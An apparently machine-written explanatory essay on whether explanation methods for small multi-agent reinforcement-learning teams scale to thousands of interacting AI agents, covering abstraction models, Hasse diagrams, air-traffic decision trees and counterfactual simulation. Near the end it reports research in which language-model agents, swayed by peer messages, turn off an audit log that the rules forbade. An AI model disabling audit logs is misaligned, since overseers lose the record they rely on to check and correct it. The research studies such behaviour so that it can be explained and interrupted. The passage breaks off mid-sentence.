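# Whether explanation methods for small agent teams scale to large populations of interacting AI agents

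## What has to be explained, and what changes when a few agents become many

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may be a trained game player, or a language model with tools such as a web browser and a command line. Explanation methods for groups of agents are techniques for telling a person what the group did, or will probably do, and why. Researchers developed many of them on small teams in simulated worlds. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports methods that summarize a team's behavior and answer questions about it for up to 19 agents. Companies now run agents by the thousand and, in consumer products, by the million. Whether the methods still work for these populations depends on the method and on how the population differs from a small team, which can be in several ways at once.

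### Three robots and a fire

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses a small example in which one flying robot and two ground robots move over a grid of squares, or "gridworld", that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. The flying robot and a ground robot must work together to rescue the victim, and both ground robots are needed to remove the obstacle. Any robot can fight the fire, but the fire is behind a wall and the obstacle.

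At every step, each robot observes its situation and picks an action: wait, move, rescue, fight the fire or remove the obstacle. The rule it uses to pick is called its policy and is usually a neural network. The robots learn their policies through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents act in a shared environment and a training algorithm adjusts their networks so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Here, a robot earns a reward when it finishes a task, and robots that finish a task together share the reward.

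An agent's trajectory is the record of what it observed, did and received in one run. For a language-model agent, the trajectory is a transcript of messages, tool calls and results. Such an agent consists of a model and ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently if their harnesses differ.

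The joint state is the list of all agents' states at one moment, which for the three robots is (x¹, x², x³). The joint action, (a¹, a², a³), is the list of their actions at that moment. Boggess and colleagues define a joint policy as a function that takes a joint state and returns a probability for every joint action. Some teams run on one joint policy, while in others, called decentralized, each agent has its own policy and sees only part of the environment.

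A team is harder to explain than one robot because the explanation has to account for the team's joint state. Suppose a ground robot stands idle beside the obstacle because the other ground robot has not arrived. The idle robot's own state doesn't explain why it is waiting, so a reader given one chart per robot has to work out the reason. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) raises this difficulty with side-by-side charts, which users have to compare to infer who is cooperating with whom.

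### What an explanation is for

People want explanations of agents for at least three reasons: to predict what the team will do on a new map, to find faults, such as a robot that never helps with the obstacle, and to learn who or what was responsible after an accident. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) propose judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures better than they could before. They also warn that when agents delegate to one another without review, the blame for an error can shift to the human overseer.

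Predicting behavior requires an account of what the policy does in general, while assigning responsibility requires an account of one particular run. The two are easy to confuse. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the answers Boggess and colleagues generate look like accounts of specific events but describe likely paths. A likely path is a good guide to the next mission, but it doesn't establish who let a fire spread in a previous one.

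For any of these uses, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it matches what actually produced the behavior. Suppose the robots rescue the victim, clear the obstacle, and then put out the fire, and someone asks why the fire came last. An appealing answer is that the robots put lives before property, but another possibility is that the obstacle was in the way. Removing the obstacle and running the same policies again can help distinguish the two. If the robots now go to the fire first, the priority explanation was false. If the fire still comes last, the obstacle explanation is doubtful, but the priority explanation remains unconfirmed because the victim may simply be closer to the start.

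Asking people whether they like an explanation does not show whether it is faithful, or even whether it is useful. When Boggess and colleagues showed 116 people the most probable behavior of a robot team, participants rated charts and animations about equally on most scales but answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts. Both displays came from the same model of the team, so the difference had nothing to do with faithfulness. The gap between how much people like an explanation and how good it is can be wider with language models, because they are best at producing fluent text. Zhu and colleagues caution that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation behind the output. They also cite a 2023 finding by Han and colleagues that experts in a field trust an explanation according to how well it fits what they already believed, which means that an unfaithful explanation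 can earn their trust.

### Five changes that go by the name of scale

"Scale" most obviously means more agents. If each robot can take five actions, three robots have 125 joint actions and twenty have 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴. Each new robot multiplies the total by five, and the number of joint states grows in the same way. On a six-by-six grid, one robot has 36 possible positions and three robots have 46,656 joint positions, not counting the state of the fire.

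These totals are upper bounds. Boggess and colleagues note that a trained team may visit only a small set of the joint states open to it. The totals also shrink greatly if the agents are interchangeable, because then it matters only how many agents take each action, not which agents take it. For N agents with five actions, there are (N+4)(N+3)(N+2)(N+1)/24 possible sets of counts.

| Agents | Joint actions | Headcounts, if agents are interchangeable |
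|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 35 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 10,626 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁴ |

When agents are interchangeable, we only need to count how many take each action, so ten thousand of them have only about four times as many possible headcounts as twenty distinct agents have joint actions.

Agents in a population often differ in model, instructions, memory, goals or position in the network. This heterogeneity is a separate change, and it makes the reduction shown in the table smaller, because it matters again which agent did what. An explanation of one agent also covers fewer of the others. Five explanations may be enough for a population with five kinds of agent, but if every agent has its own instructions and its own memory of past interactions, there may be few or no groups of similar agents.

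Agents may also join or leave. A joint state is a list with a fixed number of entries, and a new agent makes the list longer. A summary of one day's runs may describe a team that no longer exists the next day. In an open population, agents come and go and no single party builds, runs or records all of them, so it can be hard to say how many there are.

Another problem arises when the agents have no shared task or reward. The robots' tasks supply the terms of the explanation (the victim, the fire, the obstacle) and determine what counts as a fault. When agents buy and sell, a high price is a failure for the buyer and a success for the seller, and neither agent had the price level as its task. Researchers use the term emergent behavior for a group-wide pattern that no agent had as a goal. Such patterns pose additional problems for methods that examine the internals of one agent at a time.

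The last problem is incomplete records. In a simulator, a researcher can log every state and action and rerun the whole simulation, but Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of the agents' reasoning, intermediate states or exchanges with one another. Boggess warns that combining the limited views of decentralized agents may give an incomplete account or include behaviors that never occurred.

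Each of these changes can occur without the others. Ten thousand identical drones on one search mission differ from a small team only in number. Three trading programs owned by rival firms are few, but they differ in kind, share no reward, have no access to each other's records and can leave the market at any time. A method that explains the drones' behavior may be useless for the trading programs. When an experiment shows that a method "scales", it therefore matters which of these changes the experiment covered.

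### Two populations from 2026

Two cases from autumn 2026 involved far more than 19 agents, but they differ in who owns the agents, what the agents are for and who holds the records. In one, a group of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models generate.

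This population is relatively easy to explain because it had one owner and one goal, and the owner could record everything. Even so, the agents differed from one another, and OpenAI's staff intervened during the run. They asked some agents for a proof and others for a disproof, moved agents over from other problems, and carried useful ideas between groups. They also switched the agents to a further trained model partway through, so the same agent could have different policies early and late in the run.

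Reading the transcripts would take one person about 740 years without sleep, at 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token. A computer has checked the proof, so nobody has to read the transcripts to know that the result is right. But the check doesn't show which agents' ideas mattered or which wrong turns the whole group took together.

The other case is Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). About a quarter of them use Muse every day, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Meta's October earnings call. That suggests perhaps two and a half million agents are active on a given day, not counting subagents. Sheasha (2026)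 writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that a Muse agent can launch swarms of subagents, build its own tools and edit itself, so ten million copies of one product can become very different from one another.

Each of these agents works for its own user, doing tasks such as shopping, sorting email or managing a calendar. Meta also has an interest in these tasks. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Personal agents can affect one another without being a team. For example, two agents can compete for the same concert ticket, or one can read an email that another wrote.

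The records are deliberately spread across many computers. Each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud, which Sheasha calls the system of record, and only limited data leaves it, to run the model and to report on how the system is working. Сизов adds that a planned version will stop even Meta from viewing users' content. Few users would want this changed, but it means that researchers trying to explain the population's behavior could not simply ask Meta for every agent's trajectory.

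### Four questions for every method

The methods in the following sections work very differently, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

Explanation methods differ in the input they need. Some need the policies themselves, in a form that the researcher can run at will. Others need trajectories, or only totals for the population. OpenAI could in principle supply all of these for its mathematicians. An outside researcher who studies personal agents may have only totals.

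The work an explanation method requires grows with the number of agents, at a rate that depends on what the method examines. For 10,000 agents, a method that examines them one at a time makes 10,000 examinations. A method that examines every pair makes about 50 million, and one that examines every possible subset would never finish. The expense of each examination also matters. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra because the cost of the internal model is unknown. At that rate, repeating the Navier–Stokes run once without one of its agents would cost about $6.5 million, and doing so for each of the 10,000 agents in turn would cost $65 billion.

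A person has to be able to use the output. Boggess says this is difficult even for small teams, because too much redundant information overwhelms the user. A chart with one row per robot works well for three robots and tolerably for 19. With rows half a centimeter high, the same chart would be 50 meters tall for OpenAI's agents and 50 kilometers tall for Muse's.

An explanation method that is accurate for a small team may not stay accurate at scale. Zhu and colleagues argue that correct explanations of the parts need not add up to a correct explanation of the whole, since some failures arise only from the way the parts interact. The shortcuts that make a method practical for large populations, such as treating different agents as alike, can also introduce errors that were absent in the small case. These errors are harder to catch, because a skeptic can check a summary of three robots against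 every trajectory but has to check a summary of 130 billion tokens against a sample, which may not include the one message that led the group astray.

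## Summaries and answers drawn from an abstract model of the team

Boggess and colleagues run the trained team of robots, record in coarse terms what it does, and compute every summary and answer from that record, without looking inside the neural networks. Because the method needs only observed runs, it should also work for teams trained by other algorithms, although they tested it with just one. On a laptop, it answered questions about 19 robots within seconds. But a person has to specify the tasks and what to look for beforehand, and in a large population that is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

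### A model made by counting

The person who wants an explanation first chooses features, which are yes/no statements about a robot. The search-and-rescue example has six. For each of the victim, the fire and the obstacle, one feature records whether the robot detects it from a neighboring square, and another whether the robot completes the task there. The model leaves out everything else about the robot, including its exact position.

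Six yes/no features give each robot 2⁶ = 64 possible abstract states. Three robots have 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 abstract joint states, and a fourth would raise the total to almost 17 million. For N agents with F yes/no features each, the total is 2^(N·F).

The program fills in only the entries of this table that come up in the team's runs. It goes through the runs step by step, converts the situation before and after each step into abstract joint states, and counts each transition. If the team is in a certain state 40 times, and on 30 of those occasions it takes the same joint action and ends up in the same next state, that transition gets a probability of 30/40, or 0.75.

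The finished model for the three robots had 63 of the 262,144 possible joint states and 577 transitions between them. The method is practical because so few of the possible states occur, but some may be missing only because the sample was small. Boggess and colleagues evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps, so behavior too rare to appear in that many steps is absent from the model and every explanation drawn from it.

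They call the model "sound" because every transition in it happened at least once, but this doesn't guarantee that every chain of transitions happened. The model doesn't record positions, so two moments count as the same state whenever their yes/no answers match. One run may enter a state with the robots at the north end of the grid, and another may leave the same state with the robots at the south end. Joining the start of the first run to the end of the second gives a path that the team never followed, even though each of its transitions was observed.

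### The most probable path

To summarize the team's behavior, the program searches the model for the most probable path from the starting state to one where the team has finished every task. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. Giving each step of probability p a length of −log p turns this product into a sum and makes the most probable path the shortest. The program can then find that path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method.

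In the example, this path has eight states. The program keeps only the moments at which a robot completes a task and draws a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each of those moments. Robots that have the same task in the same column did it together. In this chart, the second ground robot and the flying robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and finally the flying robot fights the fire. Every summary took less than a second to generate, including the one for 19 robots.

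Even the most probable path can be unlikely. If every step had a probability of 90%, the eight-state path would have a probability of 48%, and the 24-state path for a team of five robots would have a probability of 9%.

A chart of the most probable joint behavior becomes less representative as the number of agents grows. Suppose each robot takes its favorite action 95% of the time, independently of the others. Three robots all do so at once in 86% of steps, and 19 robots in 38%. For 10,000 agents, the probability is about 10⁻²²³. Some 500 of them are typically doing something else, so the chart would show behavior that almost never happens. The counts behind the model also become uninformative, because a population that large would hardly ever be in the same joint state twice and most counts would be one.

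### Answers by Boolean minimization

Boggess and colleagues let users ask when robots do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. They allow these questions because a chart of who did what doesn't show the conditions under which a robot acts.

To answer a question such as "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?", the program sorts the model's joint states into those where the team sometimes takes a joint action that includes the rescue and those where it never does. It writes each state as a string of 18 binary digits, one for each feature of each robot. Then it looks for a short logical formula that is true of every state in the first group and false of every state in the second.

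The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds such a formula by merging strings that differ in one place. If the flying robot attempts the rescue whether or not it detects the fire, the algorithm drops fire detection from the formula. A template then turns the simplified formula into an English sentence.

"Why not" questions use the same algorithm. The first group now contains only the situation the user asked about, and the second contains the states in which the robots do take the action. The resulting formula describes how the user's situation differs from those states. For "what" questions, the program counts which action the robots take most often under the given conditions.

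Boggess and colleagues first tried directly adapting an earlier method for single robots. Its answer to the question above was that the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the obstacle. This answer may separate the two groups of states correctly, but it omits the most important fact, that a rescue takes two robots.

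The direct adaptation is also slow. With N robots and F features, the number of operations can grow as fast as 3^(N·F)/ln(N·F), which is about 134 million for three robots and six features.

### What the relevance filter adds and removes

Their solution is a relevance filter. A person tells the program which robots each task requires. A rescue, for example, requires the flying robot and either ground robot. The program then counts a joint action as a rescue only if two suitable robots take part, and it ignores the features that concern the fire and the obstacle. All three robots remain relevant, since either ground robot could help, but each now has two features instead of six, which leaves six variables instead of 18. Using only the relevant agents and features in place of N and F in the same expression lowers the bound from 134 million operations to about 400.

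Filtering also improves the answers. In an example from the user study, a robot rescues the victim when it and one of the other two robots detect the victim. The 116 participants answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly when given the filtered answers and 2.3 when given the unfiltered ones.

The table shows how long each version took to answer a "when" question. Boggess and colleagues stopped any attempt that lasted more than an hour.

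| Environment | Agents | Joint states in the model | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | over 1 hour | 0.03 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | over 1 hour | 0.07 s |
| Foraging | 4 | 15 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | over 1 hour | 0.2 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | over 1 hour | 3.9 s |

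The warehouse simulator allowed at most 19 robots, so the experiments did not reach the method's limit. They also show that the number of agents is a poor guide to how hard a team is to model. The 19 warehouse robots produced a model with 114 joint states because they repeated the same few actions, while four rescue robots with less repetitive behavior produced one with 732.

The filter helps only if few agents are relevant to each question. A rescue needs only two robots, but in a market every buyer may affect the price the others pay. If any of 100 agents could affect a task, and each had two relevant features, the bound would be roughly 10⁹⁵ operations.

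A more serious problem is that the filter puts the user's assumptions into the answer. A person specified that a rescue takes two robots, and the program didn't infer it from their behavior. The odd clause about the fire in the unfiltered answer might be an accident of the sample, or it might reflect a real fault in the policy, perhaps that the first ground robot abandons the victim whenever it notices the fire. With the filter on, the fire cannot appear in any answer about the rescue. That suits someone who wants to know how the team normally works, but it could mislead someone looking for faults, since the filter removes the connections that nobody expected.

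Boggess also reports a related method for questions about sequences of tasks, such as why the robots don't do one task, then a second and eventually a third. The method translates the question into formal logic and checks it against the same kind of model. The tests used up to nine agents.

### Teams in which no robot sees everything

The method so far needs joint states, which means knowing what all the robots are doing at each moment. In a decentralized team, no robot knows this, and there may be no common clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by the same three researchers, therefore starts from each robot's own list of the tasks it completed, in order.

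Suppose robot 1 did task A and then C, robot 2 did B and then C, and robot 3 did B and then D. The program draws one node for each task and labels it with the robots that did the task. It then draws an arrow from each task to the next one on the same robot's list, which gives A→C, B→C and B→D. Finally, it deletes any arrow that a longer chain makes redundant. The result, called a Hasse diagram, shows that robots 1 and 2 did C together, and that A and B both came before it. No chain of arrows connects A and B, because their order can't be worked out from the robots' lists.

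When the program answers a question, it separates conditions that must hold from those that "may" need to. For example, to answer when robots 1 and 2 do task C, it looks at the diagrams from many runs and marks as uncertain any task that has no fixed order relative to C.

For N agents and T tasks, drawing a diagram takes at most on the order of N·T² + T⁴ operations. That is 7,290 for nine agents and nine tasks, and about 817,000 for 10,000 agents and the same nine tasks, which a computer can do almost instantly. For a fixed number of tasks, the number of operations grows linearly with the number of agents, rather than exponentially as in the earlier method.

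But a larger population usually has more tasks. If each of 10,000 agents has its own task, T is also 10,000 and T⁴ is 10¹⁶. The actual work would be far less than this worst case if most tasks were unconnected, but the diagram would still have 10,000 nodes, too many for anyone to take in.

The researchers tested the method on teams of up to nine agents. The teams of nine had seven or nine tasks, and the largest number of tasks, 19, was in a warehouse with four robots. Processing 100 runs took less than a second in every environment, but training sometimes limited the size of the team. When the researchers trained each agent independently, the largest foraging and warehouse teams failed to learn their tasks reliably, so those results cover only five foraging agents and three warehouse robots.

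For nine rescue robots, a diagram of one run had eight nodes, while a rival display that gives each robot its own chart used 534 nodes to describe 100 runs. A hundred eight-node diagrams would have 800 nodes, and one diagram can stand in for them only if the runs resemble one another.

The nine robots produced 100 different diagrams in 100 runs. The researchers suggest presenting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here no diagram occurred more than once. They point out that the diagrams had only six different arrow counts. This is weak evidence of regularity, because two diagrams with the same number of arrows can order the tasks differently and assign them to different robots.

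The answers to questions were also hard to use. In the warehouse with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 conditions, all of them things that may have to happen first, and an operator can do very little with such a list. The rival method was worse, because it listed 267 conditions as certain when the records did not establish the order of events.

This result came from a team of only four robots. The researchers attribute it to the robots working largely asynchronously. Each robot made its own deliveries and rarely had to wait for another, so the records contain little information about whose delivery came first. Agents in a large population work like this most of the time, and adding more of them would add more "may" conditions. Boggess hopes to use language models to condense such long answers without changing crucial information.

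People found the method useful for small teams. In a study with 20 participants, they answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the rival charts. In another study, 21 participants did better with the new answers on all three kinds of question. However, the questions in the 2022 and 2025 studies were about teams of three or four robots. The programs can process teams of nine and 19 agents, but nobody in these studies tried to understand a team that large.

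### Running the explanation as a strategy

In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether their explanations were faithful by having agents carry them out. They used teams of two to four agents of the same kind and recorded 1,000 runs in each of four scenarios.

In one scenario, four tanks fight an enemy group in the strategy game StarCraft II. A memory network groups similar events and similar runs, which reduces 37,647 recorded events to 48 patterns of play. The program then splits a pattern into time intervals and averages what the agents do in each. It keeps the actions that at least two agents take and merges repetitions. The result is a short script in which the tanks back away from the enemy, spread out, back away again, advance, and then concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time in a fixed order.

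The tanks won 93.2% of their games when they followed this script and 93.7% when they followed their trained policy. The abstract of *MEASE* describes this as 93% of the original performance, but 93% is the script's win rate, which is more than 99% of the policy's. Altering one of the spreading moves in the script reduced the win rate to 88.1%, and removing the spreading altogether reduced it to 19.8%.

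A plausible but false story about the tanks would probably have failed this test, so in that respect the result is stronger evidence than the favorable ratings 31 participants gave the explanations. But it shows only that the script is sufficient to win, not that the policy works the same way. The policy responds to what the tanks observe, while the script lists actions by time and contains no conditions. A fixed list can work here because the battle varies little from game to game, and Wai and colleagues rate this scenario's randomness as low. They report playback results only for this scenario. In two of the others, objects start in random places, and a fixed list of moves would probably do much worse.

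The rule that at least two agents must take an action would also exclude almost nothing in a group of 10,000 agents, so the threshold would have to rise. The script would then leave out whatever only a few agents do. If a single agent had the decisive idea in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, such a script would probably omit it. Playback also requires controlling every agent and the environment, and a researcher can't control other people's personal agents.

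### Almost seven thousand flights

One system does explain decisions among thousands of agents. In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) plan a day of air traffic over Spain and treat every flight as an agent. Their three main test days had between 6,581 and 6,773 flights, about 350 times as many agents as the largest warehouse team.

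Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, each with a limit on how many flights may enter per hour. Planned traffic above 110% of that limit creates a "hotspot". In the simulation, each flight decides every ten minutes whether to delay its takeoff by up to ten more minutes. On July 14, 2019, these delays reduced hotspots from 92 to about 5, with an average delay of 11 minutes per flight. On July 5, the hardest of the three simulated days, about 38 of 100 hotspots remained.

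To explain these decisions, Kravaris and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the neural network. A decision tree is a series of simple tests that a person can follow one by one, such as whether the flight is in more than one hotspot. Each of the 11 possible delays, from zero to ten minutes, has its own tree, which estimates the score the network would give that delay for a given flight. The tests that lead to the estimate for the chosen delay serve as arguments for the decision, and the trees for the other delays supply the counterarguments. In the experiments, the trees picked the same delay as the network in about 90% to 98% of cases.

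This is possible mainly because all the flights use the same neural network. The thousands of decisions to explain all come from one policy, so the number of trees that imitate it doesn't grow with the number of flights. Each flight has its own route and departure time, but these are inputs to the shared policy. Agents that come in a few types can similarly share a few policies. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports training two policies, one per type of building, and using them for anything from 7 to 1,000 agents. It doesn't offer explanations, but explaining that system would mean studying two policies instead of 1,000.

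It also helps that flights affect one another only through how crowded their sectors are, regardless of which flights are in them. Each flight's policy therefore uses a few inputs, such as its hotspots, its sectors and its existing delay, so the explanation doesn't have to mention the joint action of 6,700 flights. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that take this idea further by representing all the other agents as a distribution, on the assumption that the agents are homogeneous or exchangeable.

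The rest of the setting is just as favorable. All flights pursue the same goals, the list of flights is known in advance, and the simulator records every decision. Staff also have time to study the results, because planning happens several days to a few hours before the flights.

Even so, there is too much to read. A flight can make up to 144 decisions in a simulated day, so the total across all flights could approach a million. An explanation of one decision involves up to 28 tests, or 35 when the researchers trained the trees on several days of traffic. Kravaris and colleagues built interactive displays to help users find the explanations they need. An overview shows the traffic in every sector for every hour, with a red line wherever traffic exceeds the limit. From there, a user can move to one sector and then to one flight. For example, one flight received a total delay of 100 minutes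 through 23 decisions, and a user can look up the arguments for each.

At this scale, even trees that agree with the network 95% of the time will give the wrong delay for more than 300 flights at each step, if the disagreements are evenly spread. A user who opens one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

More fundamentally, the system explains the decision for each flight but not the combined effects of those decisions. Expert staff ran into this limitation during trials. Once the exercises resembled real operations, they seldom consulted the detailed explanations except in puzzling cases, such as when a flight was delayed although it had not been in any hotspot at the start. Delays to other flights had created a new hotspot that included this flight. The tree can list the new hotspot as a reason, but it can't show which flights created it or why, because its tests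 cover only the delayed flight's own situation.

Staff also found that the plan did not always work if they accepted only some of the proposed delays. A delay that makes sense within the full plan may be pointless without the others, and an explanation of it alone doesn't show this.

In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report that users of the same prototype considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and found that the tool gave them more information than they needed during operations. They wanted to see the effects on each sector instead of each flight, along with statistics such as the total delay saved. They also said they trust the program that currently assigns delays in Europe because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them. Kravaris and colleagues concede that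 it is very difficult for a human to fully understand the prototype's explanations, because the interactions among so many agents are unpredictable.

### Inputs that an open population lacks

The air-traffic system shows that an explanation method can work with thousands of agents. An operator of 10,000 identical delivery drones could probably build something similar. An open population such as Meta's personal agents is much harder to explain, because it lacks several things that these methods require.

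One of them is a list of tasks. In the simulators, a reward shows when a robot has completed a task. Personal agents have no such signal, so someone would have to read the transcripts and decide what counts as a task and whether the agent completed it.

Mistakes at this stage can produce false explanations. Suppose two agents each try to buy the last ticket to a concert, and the list calls both attempts "buy the ticket". The program for Hasse diagrams would put both agents on one node, which would indicate that they worked together when they were rivals. Repeated tasks can also cause errors. If an agent sorts email, books a table and sorts email again, the arrows form a loop, which a Hasse diagram cannot contain. An analyst can avoid both errors by giving every attempt its own label, but then the number of tasks and the size of the diagram grow with the number of agents.

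The relevance filter needs rules about who cooperates with whom. The designer of a rescue simulator knows these rules from having written them. Nobody has written rules for how millions of personal agents affect one another, so an investigator has to guess them, even though they are often what the investigator wants to find out. If a wrong guess filters out agents that mattered, the program will still produce a short answer with no indication that it may be wrong.

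OpenAI's group of mathematical agents is an intermediate case. OpenAI could in principle extract a list of tasks from the records, such as the lemmas that agents tried to prove. But the agents invented many of these tasks during the run, so nobody could have written the list or the rules of cooperation beforehand.

A shared policy may not be available either. Muse agents are copies of one product, but the copies can come to behave differently. To imitate them all with one set of decision trees, as with the flights, the trees would need every relevant difference between the agents as input. Personal agents also affect one another in more ways than the flights, which interact only through a count. For example, one email from one agent can change what another does.

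The features are the easiest input to replace. An analyst could describe the population instead of each agent, using statements such as "more than half of the agents are offering more than the original ticket price". Six such statements allow only 64 states, however many agents there are. The program could count transitions between these states, find the most probable path and answer questions about it, much as it does for three robots.

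The answers would then describe the population and could no longer name the agents responsible. The analyst would also have to think of the right statements in advance, because a feature that is not on the list can't appear in any answer. This is reasonable to expect for a familiar danger, like a price spiral, but much harder for emergent behavior that nobody has seen before.

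## Testing what happens when one agent is removed or acts differently

The methods described so far use observed runs, which show what a team did but not what it would have done otherwise. If one car changes lanes whenever another cuts in front of it, we can't tell from the records whether the second car caused the move or both were reacting to the same junction. A counterfactual explanation is based on rerunning the scene with the second car removed or made to act differently. This is practical with five cars, but with 1,000 agents there are too many possible experiments, and removing a single agent would usually show no effect, even when the agents together produced the outcome.

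### Four commands for a driving simulator

In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the experiments. The system, AXIS, starts from a user's question, such as why vehicle 0 changed lanes to the left. The language model receives a text description of the road and each vehicle's actions so far. It can then send four commands to a simulator.

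| Command | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Add | Puts in a new vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| Remove | Runs the scene from the start without a given vehicle |
| What-if | Makes a vehicle carry out a given maneuver from a given moment |
| What | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given moment |

After a change, the other vehicles can react. A program turns the result into text, and the language model writes a provisional explanation and picks its next command. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds but stopped after about five on average. It then writes a final causal explanation from everything it has collected.

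In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and brakes, while vehicle 2 waits at a junction. According to one language model, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 didn't make its maneuver and when vehicle 1 was absent. The model therefore identified vehicle 1 as the cause.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about 10 driving scenarios, each with at most five vehicles. Five language models wrote explanations, and a sixth, Claude 3.5, judged them. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's account. It also used the explanation to predict a vehicle's goal and next action, choosing each from four options. The table compares explanations written with and without the simulator.

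| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction for four, while action prediction rose for two and fell for three. There were only 22 questions, and the falls in action prediction were of one, two and three questions and the gains in goal prediction of three to five, so none of these changes is certain by itself. The correctness scores probably overstate the benefit of AXIS, because the researchers counted the explanation from whichever round the judge had rated best for each question, whereas a model without the simulator had no rounds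 to choose from. No people took part in the evaluation.

An earlier system, CEMA, provides some evidence about larger numbers of agents. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) rewind a scene to just before the action being explained, simulate many ways it could have continued, and rank possible causes by how closely each correlates with the action across the simulations. CEMA still found the right causes with up to 20 vehicles on the road, but the added vehicles had no bearing on the action. The test therefore shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant vehicles, but it doesn't show whether CEMA can explain something that 20 vehicles caused together. Gyevnár and colleagues say it is unclear how AXIS would scale to settings with many more agents, such as warehouses.

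### What ten rounds can cover

With five vehicles, there are five single removals and ten pairs to test, so ten rounds cover a good share of the possibilities. With 1,000 agents, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and ten rounds of single removals would test only 1% of the agents. The what-if command adds many more possibilities, because each agent could have acted differently at every moment.

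AXIS doesn't have to test every possibility, because the language model selects vehicles that are likely to matter. On a road this choice is often easy, since a car that has just cut in is an obvious candidate. Even so, Llama 70B sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its whole explanation on that one result, which lowered its scores. In a large population, most agents are unrelated to any given outcome, so there would be many more chances to make this mistake.

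### When every agent can be spared

Suppose a marketplace switches to a new payment format once 60 agents have adopted it, and 100 agents adopt it. Removing any one agent leaves 99 adopters, and the marketplace still switches. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered, although together they caused the switch. Removing pairs or even groups of 40 gives the same result, because it takes 41 removals to bring the number of adopters below 60.

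If exactly 60 agents had adopted the format, removing any one of them would have prevented the switch, so each would appear decisive. Whether an agent appears decisive therefore depends on how many others did the same thing.

Redundancy of this kind is common among language-model agents, at least in the messages they exchange. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) examined decisions such as whether to turn off a system's audit log, which the rules forbade. In some tests, the deciding agent had read three interchangeable messages in favor of the forbidden action, each enough by itself to produce a violation. Deleting the most influential message left the violation rate at 99%, while deleting a group of messages selected by the paper's method reduced it to 10%. When agents wrote their own messages, 61% of the 485 violations that the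 method could analyze had redundant causes.

The method measures two things for each message, its necessity and its sufficiency. Let h(S) be the model's support for the action when it has seen only the messages in S, and let M be the full set of messages. The necessity of message i is the support lost by deleting it, h(M) − h(M without i). Its sufficiency is the support it provides alone, h(i alone) − h(no messages). A redundant message has almost no necessity but high sufficiency, so measuring sufficiency detects messages that necessity misses. The method then searches for a group whose removal works, shortlists at most eight messages, and tests every combination of them. This takes at most 6N + 258 evaluations for N messages, so the number of evaluations grows linearly with N instead of exponentially.

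But the selection gets worse as conversations get longer:

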